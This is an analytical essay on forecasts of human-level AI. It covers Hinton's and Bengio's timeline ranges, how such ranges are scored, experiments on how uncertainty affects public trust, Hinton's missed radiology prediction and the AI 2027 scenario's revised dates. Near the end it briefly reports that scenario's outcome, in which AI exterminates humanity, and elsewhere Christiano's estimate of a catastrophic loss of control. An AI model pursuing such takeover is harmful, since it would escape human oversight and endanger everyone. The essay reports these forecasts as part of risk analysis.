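Some rolling forecasts are defensible. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out that some reasonable beliefs about when AI will arrive look the same after time has passed. The simplest example is a constant chance of arrival each year, like the chance that a radioactive atom decays. If the atom hasn't decayed after ten years, the expected wait is as long as it was at the start.

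Bengio could not have used this defence. If the yearly chance is constant, the late end of a 90% interval is 58 times as far away as the early end, so a range ending at twenty years would have to begin at about four months. Bengio's late end is only four times as far away as his early one. He was claiming to know roughly when AI would come, so his range has to change as the years pass.

Hinton's looser statements fit a constant yearly chance of smarter-than-human AI surprisingly well. In February 2024 he gave even odds that it would arrive within twenty years, which corresponds to a 3.4% chance each year. At that rate, the 90% interval for its arrival runs from about one and a half years to 86, close to the "year or two" and the hundred years that he had refused to rule out in 2023. Someone with those beliefs could honestly say "even odds within twenty years" every year until it happened.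 But they would see only about a one-in-three chance of it arriving between five and twenty years from now, so they could honestly repeat that range only as a very loose guess.

Hinton may have revised his forecast at least once, rather than only rolling it forward. Amar Ujala attributes a range of three to ten years to him and traces it to an appearance on the American television programme *Firing Line*. If he did give that range in November 2026, it was a real revision. His May 2023 forecast, left unchanged, would by then have run from about one and a half to sixteen and a half years, so the new range would end more than six years sooner.

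Rolling has a drawback that speakers may not notice. If a scientist says "five to twenty years, 90%" every year and human-level AI arrives in 2035, the statements from 2023 to 2030 all contain the date and score 15. The 2031 statement scores 35, and the 2034 statement scores 95, because the scientist is still saying that AI will probably take at least five years when it is one year away. Since the late end always stays twenty years off, nobody can ever show that the latest statement was too early. But if AI does arrive, every statement made less than five years before it will have been too late, and those are the years when listeners most need a good forecast.

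### Is AI always twenty years away?

Sceptics make the same complaint about the whole field, saying that human-level AI has been twenty years away for as long as people have been predicting it. They suggest that forecasters pick such dates to get credit for working on something that will soon matter, with little risk of being proved wrong during their careers.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested the idea on 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave some indication of timing. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year, using the midpoint when the forecaster had given a range. Of the 62 predictions classed as expert, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, which the paper called weak evidence that experts prefer such dates. Of the other 33, 13 did the same. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar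 pattern, so Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise added nothing and that recent forecasts probably shared the faults of the old ones.

Both conclusions now look weaker. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* finds that the comparison of experts with non-experts relied on a misread spreadsheet. The column Armstrong and Sotala used to identify experts apparently recorded how each forecaster had made the prediction, for example by intuition or with a model. The futurist Ray Kurzweil and four other people appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accept that they made the error. Armstrong then sorted the forecasters by occupation and used a wider band, 10 to 25 years. It contained 27% of the predictions by AI researchers, 54% of those by researchers working specifically on general intelligence, and 36% of the whole set. Forecasters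 still favored such dates after the correction, but nearly two-thirds of the predictions lay outside even the wider band.

The comparison with failed predictions has a subtler flaw, because those predictions are disproportionately short-range. A forecast made in 1990 could have failed by 2012 only if it named a date within 22 years, so a forecast of "fifty years" was not yet wrong, however bad the reasoning. AI Impacts concludes that if the failed predictions nevertheless look like the whole set, the older forecasts must have differed from the recent ones, which is roughly the opposite of what Armstrong and Sotala inferred.

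AI Impacts also looked for the drift in the 65 predictions that remained after it removed duplicates and doubtful entries. If forecasters had agreed on a calendar year for AI, the predicted wait would have shrunk by a year with every year that passed. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* instead found almost no relation between the date of a prediction and the predicted wait, with a correlation of 0.13. This supports the sceptics only weakly, because most of the predictions fall within a twenty-year period. The oldest evidence is also mixed. Six predictions from before 1980 all expected AI in under thirty years. An early survey of 63 researchers by the computer scientist Donald Michie had a median of fifty years, although respondents apparently had no options between twenty and fifty.

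Surveys since 2016 count against the sceptics. In the 2016 survey, AI researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years. By the December 2024 survey, that had fallen to 18 years, a drop of 27 years in about eight. Hinton and Bengio also cut decades from their forecasts in 2023. Armstrong's midpoint rule would turn their "five to twenty" into twelve years, which is outside his original band. Hinton's 2025 repetition of the range fits the sceptics' charge better than anything he or Bengio said in 2023, but it is only one repetition.

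AI Impacts also found in the collection that surveys tended to give dates about a decade later than the public statements of similar people, as one would expect if people with exciting forecasts were the most eager to announce them. Hinton and Bengio's warnings made news, so their range may be early for the same reason, even if both reported their beliefs honestly.

### Who decides that it has arrived?

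All this scoring assumes that people will agree on when human-level AI arrives. Armstrong and Sotala found that many predictions needed interpretation before anyone could test them. When the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber forecast an "Omega point" in 2040, they wrote, readers had to study his paper to learn what would count as one. Their model of a testable prediction was Kurzweil's forecast that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine must converse well enough to be mistaken for a person.

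Even the Turing test has turned out to be an awkward check on these forecasts. Bengio wrote in 2023 that the best systems were already "essentially passing the Turing test, at some statistical threshold", but in the same essay he put human-level AI at five to twenty years away. By his account, at least, the test was easier than human-level intelligence, though it had once seemed a good stand-in for it. A forecaster could therefore be right about when AI would pass the test and still be wrong about when it would reach human-level intelligence.

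The wording of the time can cause as much confusion as the wording of the event. Armstrong had to decide whether "within thirty years" meant a range starting now or a date thirty years away. AI Impacts notes that his method might place "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" fifty years apart, though the two speakers probably meant much the same thing. Hinton's "within 10 years" of November 2026 has the same problem, since it means 2031 if it is read as a range and reduced to its midpoint, but 2036 if it is read as an end date.

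Bengio's essay doesn't define human-level AI, and his Senate statement that year referred to "most or all" knowledge work. Suppose that software can do most of this work by August 2030 but not all of it until August 2050. Someone who thinks "most" is enough would say that Bengio's range contained the date and give it 15 points. Someone who requires "all" would say that it missed by seven years and give it 155. For the 22% of researchers in the Cybernews poll of October 2026 who thought that AGI already existed, the range had failed by then, because it began almost two years too late, and it would score at least 51.

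## Do people trust a forecaster more for giving a range?

Given how uncertain Bengio was in 2023, he could expect a better accuracy score for "five to twenty years" than for any single year. But listeners don't calculate scores, and most will judge his warning long before anyone can check it. For now, his credibility depends on how a range sounds to them.

Psychologists have reasons to expect that a range could either raise or lower trust. People tend to assume that someone who speaks confidently knows more (the confidence heuristic), so a range might make a scientist seem less expert. But someone who claims to know exactly when a new technology will arrive is hard to believe.

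Experiments suggest that giving a numerical range does little harm to people's trust in a forecaster and sometimes helps slightly, while vaguely admitting doubt does more harm. If so, Bengio risked less trust by putting 90% confidence on his range than Hinton did by giving the same range "without much confidence". None of the experiments described here tested a forecast about AI, so this comparison relies on how people responded to uncertainty about football scores, unemployment figures and sea levels.

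### Advice that comes with a range

In *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice...*, a paper on advice that comes with a confidence interval, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) report 12 studies with 17,615 participants. In ten of them, sports fans predicted the results of upcoming games. In one study of American football, each participant guessed the total points in a game and then saw a statistical model's prediction. Some saw only the model's best guess, such as 45 points. Others also learned that the model gave a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. Participants then chose whether to submit their own guess or the model's, and earned a bonus if it came close. Because the bonus depended on this choice, the studies measured whether people used the advice as well as what they thought of it.

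In the ten sports studies, participants chose the model's guess about 3 percentage points more often when it came with an interval. The gain was small and statistically significant in only five of them. But in 11 of all 12 studies, including one on deaths from COVID-19, people followed the advice at least slightly more with an interval.

A range may persuade people partly by showing them how unlikely the forecaster considers their own guess. Someone who had assumed that human-level AI was fifty years away would learn from Bengio's "five to twenty years, with 90% confidence" that he thought fifty very unlikely. If he had said only "ten years", they would know that he disagreed but might suppose he considered fifty quite possible.

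In one of the baseball studies, the researchers made some of the model's predictions worse by randomly shifting each one up or down by five to eight hits. Adding an interval increased how often people followed these predictions by as much as it did for the unaltered ones. Any trust that a scientist earns by giving a range is therefore poor evidence that the range is good.

An earlier paper, *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018), separated doubts about the future from an adviser's doubts about their own judgement in 11 studies with 4,806 participants. People thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of those who gave a range of outcomes or a numerical probability. When participants had to choose between two advisers, they were more likely to pick the one whose advice was uncertain. Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better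 Than Overconfidence* notes one exception, that participants disliked it when a confident-seeming adviser added "probably".

Hinton's 2023 reply on Twitter expressed both kinds of doubt. He gave a range of outcomes, "5 to 20 years", but he also said "without much confidence", which is close to what the unpopular advisers said. At Oxford the next year he said "I'd say with a probability of 0.5". That statement is just as uncertain about when AI will arrive, but it ought to be better received because it puts the uncertainty into a number.

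### A forecast for the next hundred years

Rising seas are a closer parallel to warnings of catastrophe than football is, because the forecast is long-term, the consequences are serious and some people distrust the scientists. *Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm* (De Witte, 2019) describes an experiment by the social psychologist Lauren Howe and her colleagues with a nationally representative sample of 1,174 American adults.

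One group of respondents read that global warming would raise the oceans by about four feet over the next 100 years. A second group also read a worst case. A third read both a best case of one foot and a worst case of seven. The share who reported high trust in scientists was 7.9 percentage points higher in the third group than in the first.

Half of the respondents then read that storm surges could make the damage worse in unpredictable ways. Among them, the share with high trust was 4.9 points lower than among people who read only the four-foot estimate. If both figures use the same comparison group, mentioning this unpredictable harm turned an eight-point gain into a five-point loss. The findings held across education levels and political parties.

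These figures are imprecise because the three versions of the forecast, each with or without the storm surge, made six groups of only about 200 people each, if the split was even. A five-point difference between two groups of that size could easily arise by chance. Still, the reversal fits Howe's explanation in *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?* that people expect some uncertainty in any forecast but react badly to too much. The figures of one foot and seven feet set limits on what might happen, and mentioning the storm surge removed those limits.

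Hinton similarly removed the limits from his range in 2023, when he told the Guardian that he wouldn't rule out a year or two, or a hundred years. Bengio also allowed that he might be wrong, but he said how likely that was. Howe's evidence suggests that Hinton's candour would lose him some of the trust he had gained by giving a range.

### Numbers and words

With official statistics, researchers can change the wording of the uncertainty while keeping the estimate the same. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) compared numerical ranges with verbal hedges in four online experiments with 4,249 people in Britain.

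The first experiment had 1,122 participants, who read a short text about unemployment, India's tigers or global warming. In the unemployment text, everyone read an estimate of 1,484,000 people out of work. One group also read a minimum of 1,413,000 and a maximum of 1,555,000. Another read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Participants rated their trust in the number from 1 to 7. Across the three topics, the average was 4.52 when no uncertainty was mentioned, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal statement. The drop with the range was small enough to be chance, but the verbal statement lowered trust by a full point. It also lowered trust in the writers of the report from 4.55 to 4.19, while the range left that trust almost unchanged at 4.58.

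People who read the hedge thought the number was more uncertain than people who read the range did, even though the range gave much more information. A range shows that the statistician has done some work to estimate the possible error, and the researchers suggest that measured uncertainty looks less like incompetence.

Across the four experiments, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, conventionally a very small effect, and a verbal hedge lowered it by 0.55, a medium one. Verbal hedges also lowered trust in the source by 0.21 standard deviations, while ranges had practically no effect on it. The fourth experiment was about immigration and involved 1,050 people who matched the British population in age, gender and region. Those who opposed immigration trusted the figures less, but they reacted to the uncertainty in the same way as everyone else.

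The team then tested the effect on visitors to the BBC News website. On 15 October 2019, visitors saw one of several versions of an article that reported an unemployment rate of 3.9%, and one version added "between 3.7% and 4.1%". The 1,531 people who completed the survey thought the number less certain when they saw the range, but they trusted the number, the statisticians and the journalist just as much. The readers had volunteered, and about three-quarters were men. A range of only 0.4 percentage points is also unlikely to worry readers.

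Later experiments in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* produced a similar ranking. A plain statement that uncertainty existed lowered trust in the information more than a range did.

Van der Bles and colleagues, unlike Howe, never found that uncertainty raised trust. The difference in subject matter may explain this. People can reasonably expect a government to know how many of its citizens are out of work, so a range reveals a shortcoming they hadn't thought of, but they don't expect a scientist to know the exact height of the sea in a century. Predicting when human-level AI will arrive is more like predicting sea level, although a listener may suspect that people inside the AI companies know more than they admit.

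People may trust a forecast less when it gives a range without a best guess, as "five to twenty years" does. In nearly all the studies described so far, the range came with a best guess, but the third British experiment, with 1,200 people, also tested a range alone. Some participants read that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range of 17,000 to 215,000. Others read only that it had fallen by between 17,000 and 215,000. Trust in the number hardly changed when the range came with the best guess. When the range appeared alone, trust fell by about half a point on the seven-point scale, roughly as much as with an explicit verbal hedge. Trust in the civil servants responsible for the figure did not fall significantly in either case. This is only one experiment, and it was about unemployment, but it suggests that people may respect Hinton and Bengio as much as ever and still place less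 weight on their dates.

### How wide is too wide?

A range can be too wide to be useful. If a passenger asks when the next train leaves, "some time today" is almost certainly right, but "ten past four" would be more helpful even if the train left at a quarter past. Ilan Yaniv and Dean Foster studied this trade-off between accuracy and informativeness in 1995 and found that people often prefer a narrow estimate that misses the truth to a wide one that contains it.

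A simple penalty that captures the idea is |*t* − *m*|/*g* + ln(*g*), where *t* is the actual arrival time, *m* is the middle of the range, *g* is its width, and ln is the natural logarithm. The first term grows with error and the second with vagueness, so a lower penalty is better.

If human-level AI arrives after eight years, Bengio's "five to twenty years" contains the date, while the imaginary colleague's "three to five years" ended three years too early. Yet Bengio's penalty is 3.0, higher than the colleague's 2.7. The two penalties are equal if AI arrives after about eight and a half years, whereas the interval scores were equal at about five years and eight months. For an arrival between those two times, a listener who judged by this penalty would prefer the colleague's range, and a statistician using the interval score would prefer Bengio's. The size of the gap depends on the equal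 weight this version gives to error and vagueness. A listener who cared less about precision would start to prefer Bengio's range at an earlier arrival date.

Investors seem to want some vagueness but not much. In three experiments, Du, Budescu and colleagues (*The appeal of vague financial forecasts*, 2011) found that imprecise earnings forecasts appealed most when the range was fairly narrow, and less as it widened. They argue that investors first consider whether a single figure or a range suits the subject, then look for the most precise range that seems reasonable. If so, people would judge a forecaster less favorably for false precision as well as for vagueness.

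It is hard to say which of these the public would infer from "five to twenty years." A listener who knew that surveyed researchers spread their estimates much more widely would find Bengio's range surprisingly narrow, while someone who assumes that a Turing Award winner must have a fairly good idea of the timing would find it evasive.

Stock prices suggest that investors sometimes reward precision itself. The trade publication CFO reported on a study of companies' earnings forecasts, which found that moving from average precision to a single figure was associated with a market return about 0.48% above normal. The researchers thought managers might give precise forecasts to look in control. This evidence is weaker than an experiment, because companies that can forecast precisely may also be better run.

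Other studies found that the width of the range made little difference. In the second British experiment, with 877 people, van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the unemployment range, and made the verbal hedge milder or stronger to match. Neither change affected how uncertain the number seemed. Trust was slightly higher for the smallest uncertainty than for the original one, at 4.06 against 3.75, but trust for the largest uncertainty did not differ significantly from either. The researchers suspect that readers couldn't tell whether a range of 142,000 unemployed people was large or small. Years are more familiar, so people may be more likely to see a fifteen-year range as wide.

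Gaertig and Simmons also varied the width of the interval in one of their 2023 studies, with 1,959 participants. Some people saw a 75% interval and others saw a 95% interval, and the two did equally well. Around the same guess, a 95% interval is wider, so it is more confident but less precise, and these two differences may have cancelled out.

If that result holds for AI forecasts, the confidence level affects the interval score much more than it affects the audience's trust. Bengio's 90% makes his forecast testable, and the experiments give little reason to think that people would have trusted him much more or less if he had given a narrower range with 75% confidence.

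### After a miss

Researchers have done less work on how trust changes after a forecast fails. Earlier research had found that people become less willing to follow a statistical model after seeing it make mistakes, so Gaertig and Simmons had reason to worry that intervals might add credibility only until people saw a result fall outside one.

To find out, they first showed some participants in three baseball studies how the adviser had done in 15 recent games. These participants saw each prediction beside the actual result, with an interval if the advice they were about to receive would include one. These were 90% intervals, so a well-calibrated adviser would miss one or two of the 15 games on average and have about a one-in-five chance of missing none. Seeing the record did not change the effect of the intervals. In the first study, people who saw it were about nine percentage points more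 likely to follow the advice, but they had little other information because the researchers hadn't told them how many hits a baseball game usually has.

When a forecaster publishes many ranges, people who see 13 or 14 of 15 results fall inside the 90% intervals have good reason to trust the next one. A forecast of when human-level AI will arrive can be tested only once, so if the range is wrong, the public won't have 14 successes to weigh against the failure.

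Sarah Jenkins, Adam Harris and colleagues studied a case closer to this one, in which a communicator calls an outcome unlikely and it happens anyway. The communicator lost the least credibility when the original statement gave the chance as a number, and more when it said only "unlikely". It made no difference whether the number was a single percentage or a range.

Those studies used ranges of probability, such as "10 to 30%", not ranges of years. To get the same protection for a timeline, a forecaster would have to state the chance of an early or late arrival. Bengio's forecast implies about a 5% chance that human-level AI arrives before August 2028, but he didn't say so, and most people who heard "five to twenty years" probably concluded that it wouldn't come before 2028. Saying "There is a one-in-twenty chance that it comes within five years" would have prepared them better. Christiano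 did state his forecast this way, giving a 15% chance of a catastrophic loss of control within three years.

An early arrival would also hurt Bengio's reputation less than a late one. If human-level AI arrived in 2027, his range would be off by a year or so, but few people would blame him, because he had been urging governments to hurry. If it had still not arrived in 2044, people would remember his warning as a false alarm. None of these experiments compared a danger that came early with one that never came, though that is probably the most important difference between misses for someone issuing a warning.

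### When experts disagree

*A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) covers 48 publications containing 68 experiments with 38,947 participants. It sorts the experiments by the type of uncertainty that people read about. Technical uncertainty is a range, a probability or a margin of error. Consensus uncertainty is disagreement among experts or within the evidence. The other types are known gaps in knowledge and the general possibility that future research will change current conclusions.

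Disagreement was the most damaging. In 17 of the 48 publications, it lowered people's beliefs, their trust or their sense that scientists were certain. The review found no clear positive effect on these in any publication. Gustafson and Rice report that technical uncertainty had only positive or null effects.

That summary slightly understates the harm from ranges. The review's table includes 1995 experiments by Branden Johnson and Paul Slovic in which a range raised people's trust in the source but lowered their opinion of its expertise. The table also lists the British range experiments as harmless, although their pooled results showed a small loss of trust in the number. Gustafson and Rice add that many of the experiments were very small, and that researchers may have left studies without a clear result unpublished. The evidence still suggests that ranges are mostly harmless, while the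 evidence against visible disagreement is stronger and more consistent.

Giving a range raises some people's trust more than others'. In two experiments on climate change with 1,833 participants, Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc found that giving numerical uncertainty estimates raised trust, but in one experiment the gain appeared only among people who doubted climate change. In a later pair of experiments, the effect was stronger among Republicans than among Democrats. If AI warnings follow the same pattern, a range would raise trust most among people who doubt the warnings.

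Wide ranges make experts look as if they agree, which helped Hinton and Bengio in 2023. Suppose one scientist privately expects human-level AI in 2030 and another in 2040. If both say "five to twenty years" instead of naming those years, the public hears two experts confirming each other rather than disagreeing by a decade. Hinton was much less sure than Bengio, but most listeners had no way to notice.

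By November 2026 that appearance of agreement was gone. Within a few days the press reported several different numbers from Hinton and Christiano, and only careful readers would have noticed that the two men were predicting different events. Yann LeCun's view that superintelligence is probably decades away was also still circulating. The evidence in the review suggests that these contradictions threaten the credibility of the warnings more than the width of any one range does.

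### From football scores to AI

The ranges in the experiments differ from Bengio's in several ways, though the difference in width is a smaller problem than one might expect. Dividing each range's highest figure by its lowest gives a rough comparison of widths across points, feet, people and years.

| Forecast or estimate | Range | Highest divided by lowest | Best guess as well? | When people can check it |
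|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment, in van der Bles and colleagues | 1,413,000 to 1,555,000 people | 1.1 | Yes | Not a forecast |
| Football score, in Gaertig and Simmons | 30 to 60 points | 2 | Yes | Within days |
| Human-level AI, Bengio in 2023 | 5 to 20 years | 4 | No | 2028 to 2043 |
| Sea-level rise, in De Witte | 1 to 7 feet | 7 | Yes | Over 100 years |
| Fall in unemployment, in van der Bles and colleagues | 17,000 to 215,000 people | 13 | In some versions | Not a forecast |

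By this measure, Bengio's range is in the middle. In Howe's experiment, Americans trusted climate scientists more when they gave a range whose upper end was seven times the lower. Nobody alive today is likely to see that forecast settled. These similarities to AI forecasts make the experiment the best available guide to AI timelines, and its result supports giving ranges. However, the scientists' range came with a best guess of four feet, and "five to twenty years" has no best guess.

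The long wait for an answer may help forecasters who sound sure. In their survey of earlier research, Gaertig and Simmons note that people tend to prefer overconfident advisers to well-calibrated ones when they can't easily find out who was right. A football fan learns the score the same evening, but nobody can show before August 2028 that Bengio's five years was too early or too late, unless human-level AI arrives first. Until then, a colleague who confidently names a single year may well sound like the greater expert. That advantage would last only until the year passed, and real forecasters have faced consequences for missing their dates.

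The experiments also differ from AI warnings in who is speaking. Participants took advice from a statistical model, an unnamed adviser or officials they had never heard of, so the range was much of what they had to judge by. People who hear Hinton also hear that he won a Nobel Prize. The BBC readers already trusted the statisticians, rating them above 5 out of 7 for both trustworthiness and competence, and the range did not change that. A range may likewise do little to raise or lower trust in a scientist who is already highly regarded.

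Prestige might affect how people judge a forecaster who gives a range. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes older American studies in which 25% to 49% of participants thought a range seemed honest and competent, while 8% to 20% thought it seemed dishonest and incompetent. Few people will think a Nobel laureate incompetent for saying "five to twenty years". But some people suspect AI scientists of exaggerating, and admitting uncertainty could reassure them. This is a guess, because none of these studies varied the speaker's fame.

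The subject could also matter. Van der Bles and colleagues note that they didn't test emotionally charged topics, such as a person's own risk of cancer, where large uncertainty might provoke strong reactions. A warning that AI could kill everyone is at least as charged. Frightened listeners might focus on the five-year figure and overlook the forecaster's careful wording, while others might treat the range as a reason to dismiss the warning.

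Every experiment here also measured the response to a forecast that people had just read in full. Hinton's audience has heard several forecasts from him over the years, mostly through headlines. None of the experiments tested whether people trust a forecaster who repeats the same range two years later, when both ends should be two years closer. Listeners might see the repetition as consistency, or they might notice that the predicted dates had slipped by two years.

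The headlines also complicate the comparison between Hinton and Bengio. The experiments suggest that Hinton's phrase "without much confidence" would lower trust in him, but many journalists left it out, as his critics complained at the time. Leaving it out may have spared Hinton some distrust and given readers a firmer forecast than he had made.

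## What have missed and misreported dates cost AI warnings?

The participants in those experiments had never heard of the forecasters they judged, but Hinton is famous and has already missed a date in public. In 2016 he told a conference in Toronto that deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, would soon interpret medical scans better than radiologists. Ten years later American hospitals can't find enough radiologists, and people who think he exaggerates the danger from AI keep bringing up the forecast.

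Other forecasters have had similar trouble. The *AI 2027* team no longer expects the scenario's central event by 2027, and climate science also has a history of predicted catastrophes. In November 2026, newspapers attributed to Hinton a date he hadn't given.

### What Hinton said about radiologists

Hinton spoke at the 2016 Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence conference, according to the podcast Data Skeptic. *Is the singularity near*, which a mostly retired radiologist wrote for a website about MRI, quotes him at length. He said a radiologist was "like the coyote that's already over the edge of the cliff" and hadn't yet looked down. He thought it "just completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, because it would get far more experience. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said, then added, "It might be ten years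 but we've got plenty of radiologists already."

The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that Hinton shared the stage with Bengio and Rich Sutton, another leading AI researcher, and that nobody pushed back. Gans found the argument compelling too.

The difference between five years and ten mattered a lot to trainees. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes a Texas radiologist who says that specialist training often takes five or six years. A doctor who began in 2016 would have qualified in 2021 or 2022, about when machines would have overtaken radiologists if Hinton's five-year estimate was right. If it took ten years, the doctor would have had four or five useful years first. Hinton mentioned the ten years only to add that existing radiologists could cover the gap, so his doubt about the date did not soften his advice.

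Hospitals ignored him. American training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology places in 2025, according to figures Gans quotes. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the number of working radiologists in the United States grew by about 10% in ten years, that 7,469 radiology jobs were open in May 2026, and that average pay had reached $571,000. At the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota, the radiology staff grew by 55% between 2016 and 2025, to 400, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*.

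Gans separates Hinton's advice, which was plainly bad, from his prediction that AI would take over reading scans. The prediction is harder to judge. Gans cites Deena Mousa's analysis, which found that most radiology software looks for a single kind of finding in a single type of image. A radiologist would have to switch between dozens of programs to cover even a modest part of a day's work. Approval and payment rules have also slowed adoption. Developers who retrain an approved program need a new approval, and the public insurers Medicare and Medicaid pay only if a licensed physician does the final reading.

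In the forum thread *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton*, one commenter argued that "it might be ten years" kept the forecast open until November 2026. The commenter thought that by then deep learning should be able to replace radiologists completely, except where the law requires a doctor. That month has come, and radiologists still carry out procedures and advise other doctors, which no scan-reading program does. Hinton did much better if the test is only whether software reads some kinds of scan as well as a specialist.

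Hinton gave no percentage for his radiology forecast, but "completely obvious" can hardly mean less than 95%. If a forecast made at 95% failed, its Brier score would be 0.90, against 0.25 for a 50% forecast (lower is better). Seven years later, Hinton gave his range for smarter-than-human AI "without much confidence", and the radiology forecast may have made him more cautious.

### Why he was wrong

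*Is the singularity near* reports that Hinton changed his mind about radiologists within months of the speech, after he learned how much they do besides reading images. In May 2025 he told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had been thinking only of image analysis. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that he said he was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

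He gave his fullest account in a June 2026 interview, quoted in Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026). He now calls the forecast "way early" and gives two reasons for the error. One is that the radiologist's time makes up much of the cost of a scan, so software that speeds up the reading makes scans cheaper, and doctors then order more of them. If each radiologist reads twice as many scans but the number of scans also doubles, a hospital needs as many radiologists as before.

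The other reason was that Hinton took one former student for a typical radiologist. The student, who had a medical degree and had then taken a physics doctorate with Hinton, "didn't particularly like people" and found a post in which he only interpreted scans.

Neither reason has much to do with how fast neural networks improve, which is the subject Hinton knows best. Gans writes that scientists often extrapolate from what they know to calls for action that they don't fully understand. This matters for the extinction warnings because Hinton's claim that AI will become smarter than people resembles his prediction about scans, but his advice to governments, like his advice to medical schools, depends on institutions he knows less well.

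Most retellings of the forecast are harsher than the original. Townhall says Hinton predicted that radiologists would "no longer be a profession" within five years. Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymous archive of failed forecasts, lists the case under "Predicted arrival: 2021" and ends its quotation just before Hinton mentions ten years. Quiroz-Gutierrez includes the ten years but changes "it might be ten" to "10 at most", which turns doubt into a firm limit. The critics do have some excuse, because Hinton also compared radiologists to a coyote that has already run off a cliff, which implies that the profession has no future.

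### Jensen Huang's reply

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips train many of the most advanced AI models, regularly cited the radiology forecast in his case against alarm in 2026. El Observador's *Por qué el jefe de Nvidia mira a los radiólogos* (2026) reports that at the Milken Institute's conference in May, he granted that AI could now read scans better than any human and had spread through the whole of radiology. But he said that hospitals were hiring more radiologists, and that the world would be short of people it badly needs if everyone had listened to the forecaster. He argued that the forecasters had confused a radiologist's task, studying scans, with the purpose of the job, which is to diagnose disease and help patients.

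The argument had been about employment until September, when Huang used the same forecast against Hinton's warnings about catastrophe. In an interview published by the New York Times on 23 September, the journalist Ezra Klein asked him about Hinton's estimate of a 10% chance that AI destroys society. Huang answered that the figure was "not grounded on science" and added, "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific." *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) also quotes him as saying of people who predict doom that their "track record is literally horrible". Freedom Bunker quotes him as saying of Hinton, "All of his predictions have been wrong. Enough predictions." According to *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026), he said he would tell Hinton it was "irresponsible to say all that", and cited the advice to stop training radiologists as a prediction that had proved wrong.

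Huang himself contradicted that last claim in May, when he said that Hinton had been right about the scans. No one can yet say that Hinton's timeline for smarter-than-human AI was too early, because the range he gave in 2023 doesn't begin until 2028.

Huang was right that the 10% has no scientific basis, and Hinton agrees. According to Scribner, Hinton repeated to CNN in August that such estimates were guesses, because there isn't enough evidence to calculate a precise probability. Huang thinks a number nobody can support should stay out of the discussion. But Hinton thinks nobody can calculate the risk from a technology that has never existed, so confidence that the risk is small is also misplaced. Geo.tv's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026) reports that Hinton also told CNN that Nvidia has a commercial interest in rapid development.

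For a listener weighing the 10%, the radiology forecast is fair evidence that Hinton can be far too sure of himself and can misjudge how a new technology will fit into the working world. The best argument a sceptic can draw from it is that regulators, insurers and hospitals held back software that reads scans well, and might hold back more powerful systems in the same way. But hospitals decide when to install a program, whereas nobody decided to let OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face in July.

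Christoph Herpfer, a health economist at the University of Virginia, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that most jobs are "probably going to be reasonably safe" in the medium run, so long as AI doesn't make the leap to something like AGI. Hinton is warning about that leap, and what happened to radiologists can't settle whether AI will make it.

Cantrill (2026), in *Fool's Expertise*, goes further than Huang, who he thinks let Hinton off too lightly. He says Hinton showed poor foresight and also makes claims that "far exceed the range of his domain expertise". If Hinton had asked what radiologists do, Cantrill argues, he would have learned that they do much more than interpret images. This is a strong objection to Hinton's advice on training radiologists. It is a weaker objection to his warning about extinction, because no profession has worked with machines smarter than people, so none could tell Hinton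 what he has missed. Cantrill, an engineer, and Huang, a chip executive, don't have that expertise either.

Townhall, a conservative news site, used the forecast to argue against regulation in general. Its writer asked why anyone should trust politicians and activists who want heavy-handed rules if the "godfather of AI" could be so wrong about a field next to his own. But if nobody can predict what AI will do, nobody can predict that it will be harmless, so a government can't decide whether to act or wait based only on doubt about experts.

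The timing suggests that these attacks may have been a response to the attention Hinton was getting. A clip of his June explanation began to circulate in early September, and the Townhall piece appeared on the 10th. Hinton briefed members of Congress in the middle of the month, Huang's interview followed on the 23rd, and Cantrill wrote on the 27th. None of these critics attacked "five to twenty years", presumably because it gave them no date that had already passed, and they had to go back ten years to find one.

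### AI 2027 and its moving date

In 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, and several colleagues published *AI 2027*. In its scenario, AI agents take over the programming and research needed to build better AI, and the resulting recursive self-improvement becomes an "intelligence explosion". In one outcome, AI wipes out humanity by the mid-2030s to make room for solar farms and data centres.

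The team had expected AI to write code with full autonomy by 2027 and stressed that this was a probabilistic estimate, but the title contained only the year. A scenario has to put its events in particular years, and an obvious choice is the most likely year. That year can be a poor guide to the forecast as a whole. The illustrative lognormal curve for Bengio's range, for example, has its median at ten years but peaks at about 8.4. The chance of arrival in the twelve months around that peak is only about 10%, so a scenario set in the most likely year would probably have the wrong date even by its writers' own forecast.

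Within a year of publication, the team had revised its estimate to the early 2030s for autonomous coding and 2034 for superintelligence. TechCentral.ie's *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026) reported the change on 7 January, but the line under the headline moved the "doomer scenario" to 2030. The 2034 date appeared at the bottom of the article, so readers could come away with either year.

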